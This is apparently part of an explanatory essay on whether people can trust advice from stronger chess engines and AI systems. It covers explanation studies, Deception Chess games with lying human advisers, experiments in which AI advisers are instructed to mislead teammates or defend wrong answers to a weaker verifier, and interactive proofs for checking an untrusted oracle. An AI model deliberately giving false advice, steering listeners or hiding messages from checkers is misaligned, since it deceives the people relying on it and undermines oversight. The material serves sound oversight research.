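A player who only wants to win the current game can copy the engine's moves. But if explanations teach players something, they may also help players judge later advice.

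*Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) tested this with 60 people who knew the rules of chess but were not experts. On each of three consecutive days, the participants played nine short endgames against Stockfish. They played White, and every game began in a position that White could win in fewer than five moves. Nobody had help in the first three games or the last three. In the middle three, one group had no help, another saw the best move highlighted, and two more saw the highlighted move with a written rationale.

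The basic rationales came from the factors in Stockfish's evaluation, such as the safety of a king or a pawn's chance of promotion. The richer ones also included captures, checks and approaching checkmates. Das and Chernova measured how many of the unaided games people won, counting a draw as half a win, and how highly Stockfish ranked people's moves among the legal moves.

| Comparison | Games won | Quality of moves |
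|---|---|---|
| Highlighted moves against no help | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Basic rationales against no help | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Basic rationales against highlighted moves | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Richer rationales against no help | Richer rationales better | Richer rationales better |
| Richer rationales against highlighted moves | Richer rationales better | No significant difference |
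| Richer rationales against basic ones | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In this experiment, people who saw the best move without a reason therefore did not learn detectably more than people who practised alone. The evidence that reasons helped is fairly weak, because the groups averaged only 15 people and the basic rationales made no significant difference. The richer rationales also showed players when checkmate was close, which is especially useful in positions that White can win within a few moves. Players may have learned to look for checkmate rather than understand why a move was good. On all three days, people who saw the richer rationales were more confident that they had improved than people who saw none.

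People can also get less from an explanation than they think. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared useful explanations with empty ones. Participants solved up to ten practice puzzles and then up to five test puzzles without help. When they chose a wrong move in practice, an AI assistant recommended the right one. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third instead saw a useful explanation, such as that the move forked the king and rook with a pawn, attacking both at once.

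Each score was 1 divided by the square root of the product of moves and seconds, so a player who needed two moves and 50 seconds scored 0.1.

| Explanation in practice | Practice score | Test score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | −7% |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 | −21% |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 | +2% |

Players who saw empty explanations did significantly better in practice than those who saw none, perhaps because the explanations gave them confidence. In the test, they did significantly worse than players who had seen useful explanations. Players who had seen useful explanations did better than those who had seen none, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The test scores don't show that empty explanations were worse than none.

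All three groups were about equally satisfied, and the useful explanations did not get significantly higher ratings for how much they explained than the empty ones did. A developer who relied on a satisfaction survey would therefore have missed the difference in what the explanations taught. The results depend partly on which test attempts the researchers counted. Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 attempts, a similar share from each group, because players had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes.

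Chess players can also learn from an engine without written explanations. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and humans generally did not. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself. They compared its internal activity along strong and weak lines of play to find features that distinguished the two. They kept those that another AI system could learn and that appeared more clearly in AlphaZero's games than in human ones.

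Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied example positions and parts of AlphaZero's search that showed how play might continue. All four performed better afterward. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since Schut and colleagues compared the players with their own earlier results. Grandmasters are also unusually good at working out an idea from a few lines of play. A beginner shown the same positions might learn no more than Das and Chernova's players did from highlighted moves.

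### Whether the commentary is true

Most players need an explanation in words, which engines don't provide and language models write easily. Unfortunately, the models often misdescribe the board.

In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) tried to make such commentary more accurate. They trained simple detectors to recognise 21 chess concepts, such as king safety, in an engine's internal activity. For each move, they then gave the language model GPT-4o an engine's evaluation and the concepts the move had affected most. Five strong amateur players judged comments on 50 moves, including some written by people on a chess forum.

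| Who or what wrote the comment | Correctness (0 to 1) | Fluency (0 to 1) | Comments with an illegal move or a missing piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the forum | 0.62 | 0.62 | Not given |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.36 | 0.84 | 46% |
| GPT-4o with the engine's evaluation | 0.43 | 0.85 | 28% |
| GPT-4o with the evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.91 | 20% |

GPT-4o alone wrote much more fluently than the people on the forum but was much less accurate. Information from the engine made simple errors less common but did not help with harder judgments. With or without the engine, about 28% of comments misjudged a long-term advantage, and about a third misjudged the move or position as a whole.

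Hebbar and colleagues later developed a way to check commentary one statement at a time. A language model splits the commentary into claims, and each claim into smaller statements. It checks these with more than 15 chess tools, which can list the squares a piece attacks, play out a line or get an evaluation from Stockfish. According to one comment, for example, a queen move to e4 centralised the queen, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared an invasion along the e-file. The tools showed that the queen had moved to the centre but did not attack b4, and that a pawn on e5 blocked the file.

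Hebbar and colleagues applied this method to commentary on 325 moves. They tested some models both with and without chess tools. For 125 of the moves, they also measured how many of the ideas in expert commentary appeared in each model's commentary.

| Model | False statements without tools | False statements with tools | Expert ideas covered without tools | Expert ideas covered with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
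| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

Access to tools reduced false statements for every model, but even the best model missed almost two fifths of the experts' ideas. A claim with several parts is wrong if any part is, so a few false statements can make many claims wrong. Only 59% of GPT-5.4's claims were entirely correct with tools, compared with 54% without them.

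GPT-5.4 was especially poor at recognising bad moves without an engine. Stockfish rated 41 of 265 clearly good or bad moves as bad. GPT-5.4 criticised 39 of the 265, but the reported scores imply that only five of those were bad. It explained most of the bad moves without criticising them. With tools, it criticised 43 moves, including all 41 bad ones. This shows that GPT-5.4 could report an engine's verdict accurately, but not that it had become better at judging moves.

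The true rate of false statements may be higher than the rate in the table. Human players agreed with the checker 83% to 94% of the time when it rejected a claim, but only 14% to 57% of the time when it accepted one. The tools still made the checker much better. Of 29 claims that all four human players had confidently rejected, it missed 21% with tools and 48% without them.

A judge that reads the commentary as a whole can miss even more. Hebbar and colleagues tested one that Kim and colleagues had built from a language model with access to an engine's evaluation. It gave a relevance score of at least four out of five to 40% of the 264 commentaries they tested it on, even though at least half of the statements in each were false.

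### Good moves with bad reasons

A model can recommend a good move and still explain it badly. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a system that connects a small language model to the neural network of a strong chess engine. In each of seven training rounds, QUEEN explained the positions after its three most promising moves, a second language model combined these into an explanation of the original position, and QUEEN trained on the combined explanations. It then had an estimated Lichess rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 and well above the 2071 of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model.

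Bhaskar and colleagues counted a move as a mistake if it reduced the expected chance of winning by at least 10%. In 1,000 positions from ordinary games, QUEEN recommended a move that wasn't a mistake 97.1% of the time, but only 66.6% of its principal variations contained no mistakes. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, the figures were 91.6% and 68.8%.

These results show why an error in an argument may not be a good reason to reject its conclusion. Suppose a player has a perfect checker and rejects any move whose principal variation contains a mistake. In the ordinary positions, the player would reject 334 of QUEEN's 1,000 moves, but only 29 of these would be bad. The other 305 would be good moves with a mistake later in the line. By the formula in the first section, this policy would be better than following every move only if a bad move did more than about ten times as much harm as a good move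 did good. The player would do better to correct the mistake and check whether the recommended move still works.

QUEEN's explanations were also weaker than its play. GPT-5.6 Sol, used as a judge, gave them 2.76 out of 5 for using chess ideas correctly and describing the purpose and consequences of moves accurately. It gave its own explanations 3.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 3.30. A model may favour its own way of writing, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that their training method can pass a false description from one round to the next, even while QUEEN's moves improve.

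An explanation can also fit a bad move without revealing that the move is bad. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, solve 200 endgame puzzles and explain its answers. She then removed every mention of a specific move and asked the same model to guess which move each explanation supported. The model guessed its original move 38% to 40% of the time, depending on the style of explanation, and the correct solution only 6% to 9% of the time. Two other models guessed the original move less than 10% of the time, so the explanations contained little information that those models could use.

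Parfenova also gave another model explanations from unrelated puzzles. The share of puzzles in which that model ranked the correct move among its top three fell from 42% to 26% with short explanations, and from 40% to 22% with longer ones that calculated variations. The test used only 50 puzzles and models that are no longer current, but it shows that irrelevant reasoning can make an AI system that reads it less accurate.

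A true statement about a position can also fail to explain anything. In one position from *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026), the statement that Black had a pawn on d6 was true after the best move and false after a weaker one. But it did little to explain why the best move was better, because the pawn was still on d6 when White began with the best move and then wasted the advantage.

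Press and Golubev used this kind of case to test explanations automatically. For each of 100 positions from master games, they gave a language model four later positions in which the best move had kept an advantage and four that followed a weaker move. The model wrote rules, as short computer programs, to tell the two groups apart. The researchers then tried the rules on 24 new positions: eight that kept the advantage, eight that followed the weaker move, and eight in which the player had started well but lost the advantage later. A rule's score was its lowest success rate on any of these three groups, so recognising a particular arrangement of pieces was not enough to score well.

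When the researchers asked for rules directly, Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 6.2%. One of Fable 5's rules checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's was on a5. It fitted every example the model had seen but scored zero on the new positions. The researchers then had each model propose general rules, test them on 200,000 positions and keep those that were more common in winning positions than losing ones. Choosing explanations from these rules raised the scores to 29.6% and 20.5%.

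Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation without knowing which was which. They preferred those from the tested rules in 60% of 232 choices, but the margin of error was wide enough to include an even split. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time, so even experts may be unreliable judges of which explanation is better.

Nobody built these engines or models to make the player lose, so the experiments measure how useful and accurate chess advice is when it is meant to help, not how well players would resist manipulation by a dishonest adviser. Checking each statement would catch invented pieces and illegal moves, but not an argument that misleads by omission.

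## What happens when chess advisers may be lying?

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested testing whether advice from three chess experts would help a weak player even if two of them were lying. The aim was to learn whether people could get useful safety research from AI systems they couldn't trust. Zane, a LessWrong user, recruited volunteers and ran two games. The player had three human advisers who could argue with one another as much as they liked, rather than the single oracle in Miller and colleagues' 2020 proposal.

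### The first game

*Deception Chess* describes a game between Alex, who was rated roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the program Komodo 12, which Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. The advisers were rated about 1500 to 1600. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the points, and a player rated 300 points above can expect about 85%. Alex would therefore probably have lost playing alone and won by following honest advice.

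Alex won, but then put 70% on one of the liars, Aphyer, being the honest adviser. The honest one was Zane.

Aphyer had given mostly good advice to gain Alex's trust, planning to betray him later. But Komodo played worse than expected, and the game ended before Aphyer did much damage. The other liar, Adam, was more aggressive. He suggested White's first big mistake, a pawn push on move 17, and Zane didn't see what was wrong with it. By the end, Adam thought Alex barely trusted him anymore.

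On move 21, Zane wanted to put the queen on d5. Aphyer privately agreed that this was the best move, and so argued against it, warning that Black might trap the queen and that Zane was probably plotting to help Black. Alex believed this and moved the queen to d3. An engine later showed that Black could have trapped the queen on d5, so the warning Aphyer had made up saved Alex from a mistake that might have lost the game.

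On move 30, Zane recommended giving up a pawn to reach an endgame that he thought was winning. Everyone else found the sacrifice suspicious, and Alex played something else. One move later, Alex pushed the same pawn and won Black's queen for a rook and the pawn. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should avoid recommending good moves that look suspicious. A commenter suggested naming the best move and then offering a safer-looking one for a player who didn't trust the first.

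Alex concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers. He found it much easier to compare their suggestions than to think of a good move himself, and he treated agreement among all three as a strong signal. This was reasonable because one of them had to be honest, but it could not protect him when the honest adviser made a mistake and the liars endorsed it.

Because one adviser was honest, the suggestions also usually included at least one sincere attempt at a good move. A listener with a single anti-aligned oracle could not count on this. One titled player who volunteered for the games described offering students three moves and asking which was best. The students compared the three carefully and missed a fourth move that gave immediate checkmate.

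### The second game

Max, the player in the second game, was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. Max lost to Komodo 10, which was officially rated 1400 but was probably weaker.

On move 17, the honest adviser, Conor, strongly recommended trading queens, but Max followed the two liars, Blake and Henri, and moved a knight. On move 22, Blake told him to take a rook. Conor insisted this was a horrible blunder, but Max was afraid of running out of time and took the rook immediately. White then took his queen. Max could have seen this by looking one move ahead, so he made the mistake because of time pressure rather than because the argument was too deep to follow.

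After the game, Max was sure that Blake had lied. He had thought there was only one liar, but when Zane told him there were two, he correctly named Henri as the second with 90% confidence. His misunderstanding may have mattered during the game. If only one of the three advisers had been lying, any two who agreed would have included an honest one, but on move 17 the two who agreed were both liars.

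The two games support different conclusions, because Alex chose good moves but misjudged his advisers, while Max identified the liars, perhaps only with hindsight, and still lost.

Zane worried that the wider gap in skill had helped the liars. The advisers could discuss little beyond the next move or two with Max, so they argued about general strategy, where Conor found it harder to show he was right. Max also misread chess notation and played at least one move that nobody had recommended. Commenters disagreed about whether these mistakes spoiled the test. One argued that people advised by AI will make elementary mistakes too, and that a good adviser has to prevent them. Another replied that a beginner who kept misreading the notation would lose even with three honest advisers.

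### Two written debates

In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) invited LessWrong readers to judge arguments about two chess positions. He wrote the arguments for both an honest adviser and a deceptive one.

In the first position, readers saw a finished debate. The honest adviser wanted Black to move the queen to c5, and the deceptive one wanted to trade queens. Three of the five readers who gave a choice picked the deceptive adviser's move. They included a player rated 2100 by the US Chess Federation and another rated 1900 on Chess.com, both stronger than the players Willis had in mind. The 2100-rated player called one of the honest adviser's arguments "total nonsense", although Willis said the argument was what he really thought.

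Much of the debate concerned a single line of play. The deceptive adviser ended the line after 12 moves (counting each side's moves separately), with a white knight attacking two black pieces at once. The honest adviser continued it for seven more moves, to a position that was supposedly winning for Black. Readers could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on how far they were able to follow the line.

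One reader, rated about 1450, spent more than 20 minutes on the position and at first favoured the honest adviser. But he couldn't check the line beyond about three moves, and he noticed that the adviser had overlooked a strong bishop move. He switched to the other adviser, saying he now had to go with whichever was more persuasive. An engine later confirmed that he was right about the bishop, but the honest adviser's recommendation was still better. As with QUEEN's principal variations in the previous section, a flaw in the argument was a poor reason to reject the move.

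Of the two readers who chose correctly, one distrusted the deceptive adviser for leaving out some of the opponent's possible replies, and the other guessed that such an unnatural-looking move must have come from a computer. Neither decided by checking the long line. The position was also a weak test, because both moves left Black with the better game.

The second position had a much clearer answer. White could play h3, which defended a pawn, or h4. An engine rated h3 at about +2 pawns and h4 at about −2. By the Lichess formula in the previous section, choosing h4 would reduce White's chance of winning from about 68% to 32%.

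This time readers could question the advisers. The reader who had switched sides asked both about several lines. He also bluffed, telling them he trusted neither and asking which of two other moves was better. He ended up 75% confident that the liar was honest, and played h4. Either of the two moves he had asked about would have kept the position level.

The liar had claimed that if Black answered h4 by taking a pawn on g4, White could win material with a series of checks and captures. The reader accepted this and asked only about Black's other replies. Yet when asked about another move, the honest adviser had mentioned that the same series of captures would win material but leave Black slightly better, because White's rooks would have little to do. The reader never asked whether this was also true after h4.

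Willis thought that asking the honest adviser another question would have revealed the disagreement, but might not have shown which adviser to believe. Even after seeing the engine's analysis, the reader couldn't tell why Black was winning six moves later. Under the rules, the advisers couldn't respond to each other's answers, so the honest one couldn't point out the error unless asked. A later section considers debates in which advisers can respond to each other.

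### Designing a better test

Two games and a handful of written replies can't show how often liars succeed. The liars were much better at chess than the people they advised, but far weaker than a master or a strong engine. Either of those would probably have avoided Aphyer's mistake on move 21. Nobody played with three honest advisers for comparison. Because every adviser could give reasons, the games also don't show whether Alex and Max would have done better or worse if the advisers had only recommended moves.

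Commenters proposed several improvements. One was to use single positions in which strong players agree on the best move but weak players can't find it. This would take less time, and players couldn't identify the liars from how their earlier suggestions had worked out. Another was to give the player one adviser with a secret goal for ten games in a row, which would be closer to consulting a single oracle. A third was to choose an opponent weaker than the player, so that a loss would be stronger evidence that the liars had done harm.

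One commenter wanted to start with a test in which no adviser lies. A player would consult two chess engines of different strength without knowing which was stronger. In one version, the player would see only the engines' recommended moves and evaluations. In another, the player would also see lines of play. In a third, the player could use the engines in any way, including playing them against each other. Comparing the player's results would show how much seeing the lines helped.

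The same commenter expected a single recommendation to reveal little about an adviser. A gap of 300 rating points is enough to distinguish two players fairly well over a game. If a game consisted of 30 equally important moves, distinguishing them by one move would require a gap about √30 times as large, or more than 1,600 points. If a few moves decided most games, telling the players apart would be easier, but only on those moves.

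A player can sometimes expose a bad recommendation without hearing any argument. *Playing Chess With the Devil* describes Alice, a weak player whose chess program is perfect except in one position. For simplicity, the puzzle has no draws. Before following a recommendation, Alice has the program play both sides to the end of the game, first from the recommended move and then from each alternative. If the recommended move leads to a loss and another leads to a win, she switches. If she has 30 legal moves and each game lasts another 40 moves, the program has to play about 1,200 moves, but Alice doesn't have to understand any of them.

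Her method works because the program errs only once. An anti-aligned oracle could also play badly in the trial games to make its recommendation look good. As a safeguard, commenters on the chess games suggested letting the advisers play the position out against each other, so that a liar could win only by finding good moves. The organiser ruled this out because people taking an AI system's advice on safety could not rehearse the outcome in a similar way.

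### Experiments with AI advisers

Later researchers replaced the human liars with AI systems. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three people played a trivia game with an AI assistant that gave answers without reasons. After ten rounds, the assistant began choosing some wrong answers to harm the team, and nobody had warned the players that it might. This lowered their scores, even though they gave its answers less weight as they saw it make more mistakes. A hostile adviser can therefore do harm without giving reasons, but the experiment didn't test one that gave reasons for comparison.

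*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) also uses chess, with AI systems as both advisers and listeners. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed four possible moves and voted on which to play against a chess engine. In some games one copy had instructions to mislead the others, and in other games one member was honest but weak at chess. The researchers also tested the effect of warning the team that a member might be lying. The table gives the median evaluation at the end of 20 games, in hundredths of a pawn. A single copy playing alone scored 0.

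| Team | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest members | +198 | +46.5 |
| One weak but honest member | +91 | +64 |
| One liar, with early strategies | −116 | +72 |
| One liar, with improved strategies | −284.5 | +145 |

A liar did far more damage than an incompetent member. The warning helped a lot when there was a liar, but when there wasn't, honest members began accusing one another and sometimes themselves. Whether to give a warning depends on how likely a liar is, though Le Mercier and colleagues advise against it. If we treat the medians as averages, a warning is worth giving when the chance of facing the more effective liar is above about 26%, or above about 45% for the less effective one.

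The AI systems struggled to judge the advisers too. When the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find the liars by reading complete discussions, it missed 61% of them. Reassurance from a separate detector could also do harm. In teams with no liar, members who had correctly supported the best move against the majority gave it up 31% of the time, and 85% of the time when the detector reported that none of their teammates looked suspicious. The detector was more useful when it silently removed suspected liars instead of reporting on them, which raised the score against the stronger liar from −284.5 to +262.

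In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) similarly found that AI models could usually tell when a recommended action was bad, but often took it anyway. Six models tried to avoid dangerous websites, online scams and insecure code while another model advised them. Malicious advice lowered their success rate by about 41 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by about 20. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate the recommended actions from −1 to 1, the malicious recommendations averaged −0.47 and the helpful ones 0.54.

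Robinson and colleagues then separated the recommendation from its supporting arguments. They had the model extract the recommended action in one query, rate that action without seeing the advice in a second, and choose an action independently in a third. A formula combined the results. This raised success under malicious advice by 36 points but lowered it under helpful advice by 17, so it would help overall only if the adviser were more than about 32% likely to be malicious. In effect, the method turns an argument-giving oracle into a verdict-only one and checks the verdict separately. But it also adds the model's own choice, so the improvement may not come entirely from removing the arguments.

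## Can a listener check an answer they could not have found?

The reader in Willis's chess debate who couldn't check a line beyond three moves followed the more persuasive adviser. For some questions, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it, so the listener doesn't have this problem.

### Certificates and interactive proofs

In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2^67 − 1, a 21-digit number, is not prime. His method didn't reveal the number's factors, and nobody found them until 1903, when Frank Nelson Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Anyone can confirm this with one long multiplication.

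Computer scientists call evidence like this a certificate, or a witness. A type of yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every true "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The check is complete, meaning that every true claim has a certificate that passes, and sound, meaning that no false claim does.

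"No" answers are often harder to prove than "yes" answers. One seating plan is enough to prove that wedding guests can be seated without putting enemies at the same table, but proving that no such plan exists may mean ruling out an enormous number of plans.

Interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, let the verifier ask the prover questions, make random choices and accept a small risk of error. The verifier must work quickly, but the prover may have unlimited computing power. As in the first section, the verifier must accept a true claim from an honest prover with probability at least 2/3 (completeness), and a false claim from any prover with probability at most 1/3 (soundness).

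### Turning verdicts into proofs

A listener can sometimes extract a certificate from an oracle that says only "yes" or "no". Satisfiability, the best-known problem in NP, asks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Suppose a host is thinking of inviting Ann, Ben and Cara to dinner, under four conditions:

- Ann or Ben must come.
- If Ann comes, Cara must come.
- Ann and Cara can't both come.
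- Ben and Cara can't both come.

| The host's question | The oracle's answer | What the host concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Does any guest list meet the conditions? | Yes | A list exists |
| Does one meet them with Ann on it? | No | Leave Ann out |
| Does one meet them with Ben but not Ann? | Yes | Invite Ben |
| Does one meet them with Ben and Cara but not Ann? | No | Leave Cara out |

The host now has a complete list, Ben alone, and can check it against the four conditions. With only three possible guests, she could have tried all eight lists herself. With 100 possible guests, there would be about 10^30 lists, but she would still need only 101 questions.

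If no list meets the conditions and the oracle falsely says one does, the list she ends up with will break at least one condition. She will therefore never accept a false "yes", whatever the oracle's aims. But she has no protection if it falsely answers "no" to her first question.

When several lists meet the conditions, an anti-aligned oracle could also steer the host to whichever valid list it preferred. A false "no" about Ann would make the host leave Ann out, and the final list might still pass every check. As with Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, many one-bit answers can add up to a long message. The check protects the host only against problems she thought to include among the conditions.

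One-bit replies can also prove some "no" answers. Two networks of dots joined by lines count as the same if someone can match the dots of one with the dots of the other so that all the lines correspond. Such a matching is a certificate that the networks are the same, but an oracle that says they are different has no matching to show.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found an interactive proof for showing that two networks are different, a problem known as graph non-isomorphism. The listener secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks, redraws it with the dots shuffled, and asks the oracle which network the drawing came from. If the networks are different, a sufficiently powerful oracle can always tell. If they are the same, the drawing is equally likely to have come from either, so even an all-powerful oracle can only guess.

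The oracle sends one bit per round. A false claim passes one round half the time and all 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, or one in 1,048,576. The 20 bits contain no reasons, but they convince the listener as a good argument would because she chose the questions and kept the coin tosses secret.

Shamir showed that interactive proofs exist for every question a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes who wins a chess-like game on a large board, provided the number of moves is limited. A full proof like the one for the Saavedra ending can at least double in size with each extra move. In Shamir's interactive proof, the verifier instead asks the prover a manageable number of questions about an algebraic version of the game, but the prover may need an impractical amount of time to answer them.

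### Proofs that reveal nothing else

In the network protocol, the listener already knows the right reply to every question, because she tossed the coin. The oracle's replies tell her only that it can distinguish the networks. Cryptographers call a proof with this property zero-knowledge. The formal test is whether someone could produce a convincing record of the conversation without the prover's help. Here they could, by tossing coins and writing down the right replies. (A dishonest listener might send a third network to learn something from the reply, so the full version first makes her prove that she knows the answer to her own question.)

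Cryptographers developed zero-knowledge proofs to protect the prover's secrets, but the network protocol also protects the listener. Suppose a program runs all 20 rounds and reports only whether every reply was right. The oracle can then influence just one bit, by failing on purpose, so it has no more opportunity to persuade than if it had said "yes" or "no". Yet the program's "accepted" is far better evidence than the oracle's bare "yes".

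Zero knowledge alone would not stop a hostile oracle from sending hidden messages, because it limits only what an honest prover reveals. In many zero-knowledge proofs the prover picks random numbers, and the oracle could hide a message in them. In the network protocol, the listener's coin flip determines each correct reply, so the oracle can't hide a message without giving a wrong reply.

Nobody can yet turn an ordinary conversation with a language model into a proof of this kind. Zhang and colleagues show that stopping a review as soon as there is enough evidence preserves the property if the full review had it. But they don't construct a full review that has the property, and in their examples it holds trivially, because the reviewer could have computed everything the model knows.

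### Proving can be harder than answering

The dinner host needed only an oracle that could decide whether a list existed. *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1992) examines whether the ability to answer a type of question is always enough to prove the answers. It is enough for satisfiability and the other hardest problems in NP, but it may not be for some easier ones.

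The main example comes from arithmetic on a clock face. On a clock with 77 hours, 10 × 10 is 100, which is the same as 23. So 23 is a square on this clock, and 10 is its certificate. If the clock has *N* hours and *N* is hundreds of digits long, finding a square root is as hard as factoring *N*.

If an oracle can tell squares from non-squares but can't factor, it can still prove that a number is not a square with a protocol much like the one for networks. The listener tosses a coin and sends either a random square or a random square multiplied by the number in question, and the oracle says which it received. But Bellare and Goldwasser knew of no general way for this oracle to prove that a number is a square, though they had a method for some kinds of *N*, such as products of two primes.

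Bellare and Goldwasser also proved that NP contains questions for which proving a "yes" is harder than knowing it, even when the prover and the listener can converse and toss coins. The proof relies on an unproved assumption, similar to the belief that P and NP differ but about problems with vastly longer running times. The questions it produces are artificial, and they said that a natural example would be much more interesting.

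A listener who accepts only proved answers may therefore have to reject some that the oracle knows to be right. Shu and colleagues measured a different loss, in which true claims had formal proofs but the AI agents often failed to find those proofs in time.

### When the checker is a person

The theory of interactive proofs assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly, which people don't. Zhang and colleagues therefore assign two numbers to each check. The false-pass rate *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly. The reliability *c* is the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. A check is sure to catch a false claim only if it hits on a flaw and the person doesn't slip, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

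*1 − c(1 − q)*.

The reviewer keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each time the claim passes a check, the reviewer divides the score by this number, which raises the score. The reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. For a limit of 5%, the score has to reach 20. The reviewer rejects the claim if it fails a check or if time runs out first.

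This rule keeps the chance of ever accepting a false claim at or below *δ*, however the oracle adapts its replies. Suppose a false claim passes each check with probability 0.5. The score is then equally likely to double or fall to zero, so on average it stays the same. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

The guarantee for true claims is weaker. In each round, the oracle has to give an adequate reply and the person has to check it correctly. The chance that the person accepts a true claim is at least the product of the probabilities that each of these steps succeeds, so every extra round lowers the guarantee.

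Suppose an oracle draws up a schedule that must meet 20 requirements, and the schedule violates one of them. If a reviewer picks requirements to check at random, and may pick the same one twice, each check has a 95% chance of missing the violation. She would need 59 checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5%, since 0.95^59 is about 4.8%. Checking each requirement once would take 20 checks and would find the violation.

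Now suppose she makes a mistake in 1% of checks. She then needs 60 passes instead of 59, by Zhang and colleagues' formula. If every mistake makes a satisfied requirement look violated, a correct schedule passes all 60 checks only 55% of the time, even when the oracle's replies are perfect.

| How the reviewer checks | Number of checks | Highest chance of accepting the bad schedule | Lowest chance of accepting a good one |
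|---|---|---|---|
| At random, without mistakes | 59 | 4.8% | 100% |
| At random, with 1% mistakes | 60 | 4.8% | 55% |
| Each requirement once, without mistakes | 20 | 0% | 100% |
| Each requirement once, with 1% mistakes | 20 | 1% | 82% |

Random checks work badly here because only one requirement in 20 reveals the fault. A second oracle that pointed to the violated requirement would reduce the work to a single check, which is part of the appeal of debate. Zhang and colleagues give a harder case, with 100 requirements and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time. She would need 332 passed checks, and a correct schedule would almost never pass them all. If she chose only one check in five at random and used the rest to follow up on anything suspicious, she would need 1,663, because the follow-ups have no guaranteed chance of finding the fault.

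Random checks work much better when one mistake shows up in many places. Suppose an oracle multiplies two large square tables of numbers (matrix multiplication). The listener can randomly mark each column of the answer 0 or 1 and add up the columns marked 1. She can then calculate what the totals should be from the original tables without multiplying them in full. If any entry in the answer is wrong, at least half of the possible markings will expose it. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, direct multiplication takes about two billion steps, while each check takes about six million. A wrong answer passes 20 such checks less than one time in a million.

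Breaking up the work can also help a person who makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared full multiplication with random checks for tables with 20 rows and columns, aiming to accept at most 5% of false answers and at least 90% of true ones. They assumed that a person would do the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, which would let through up to 6.2% of false answers. Five random checks met both targets, accepting at most 3.3% of false answers and at least 91.1% of true ones. But the result depends on guesses about how demanding each task is. When they halved the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, it also met both targets and accepted more true answers than the random checks.

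Nobody has measured these reliabilities in people facing a hostile oracle. An average success rate wouldn't be enough, because an oracle might answer accurately but present the evidence so confusingly that the reviewer makes mistakes. The guarantee holds only if the reviewer's reliability stays above the assumed level even then. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

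### Language models as checkers

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model, the prover, defended an answer and another, the verifier, could accept it, reject it or challenge its weakest part. They used 198 difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond test and 513 from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that covers many subjects. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged.

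| Test | Prover | Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% |

On the harder test, Haiku 4.5 accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. It may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

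In another test on the science questions, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku 4.5 accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When the researchers also told Sonnet 4.6 that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, the number rose to 18, a difference that could easily be chance. Haiku 4.5 accepted a larger share of Sonnet 4.6's honest mistakes, perhaps because these are more common on questions that are hard for both models.

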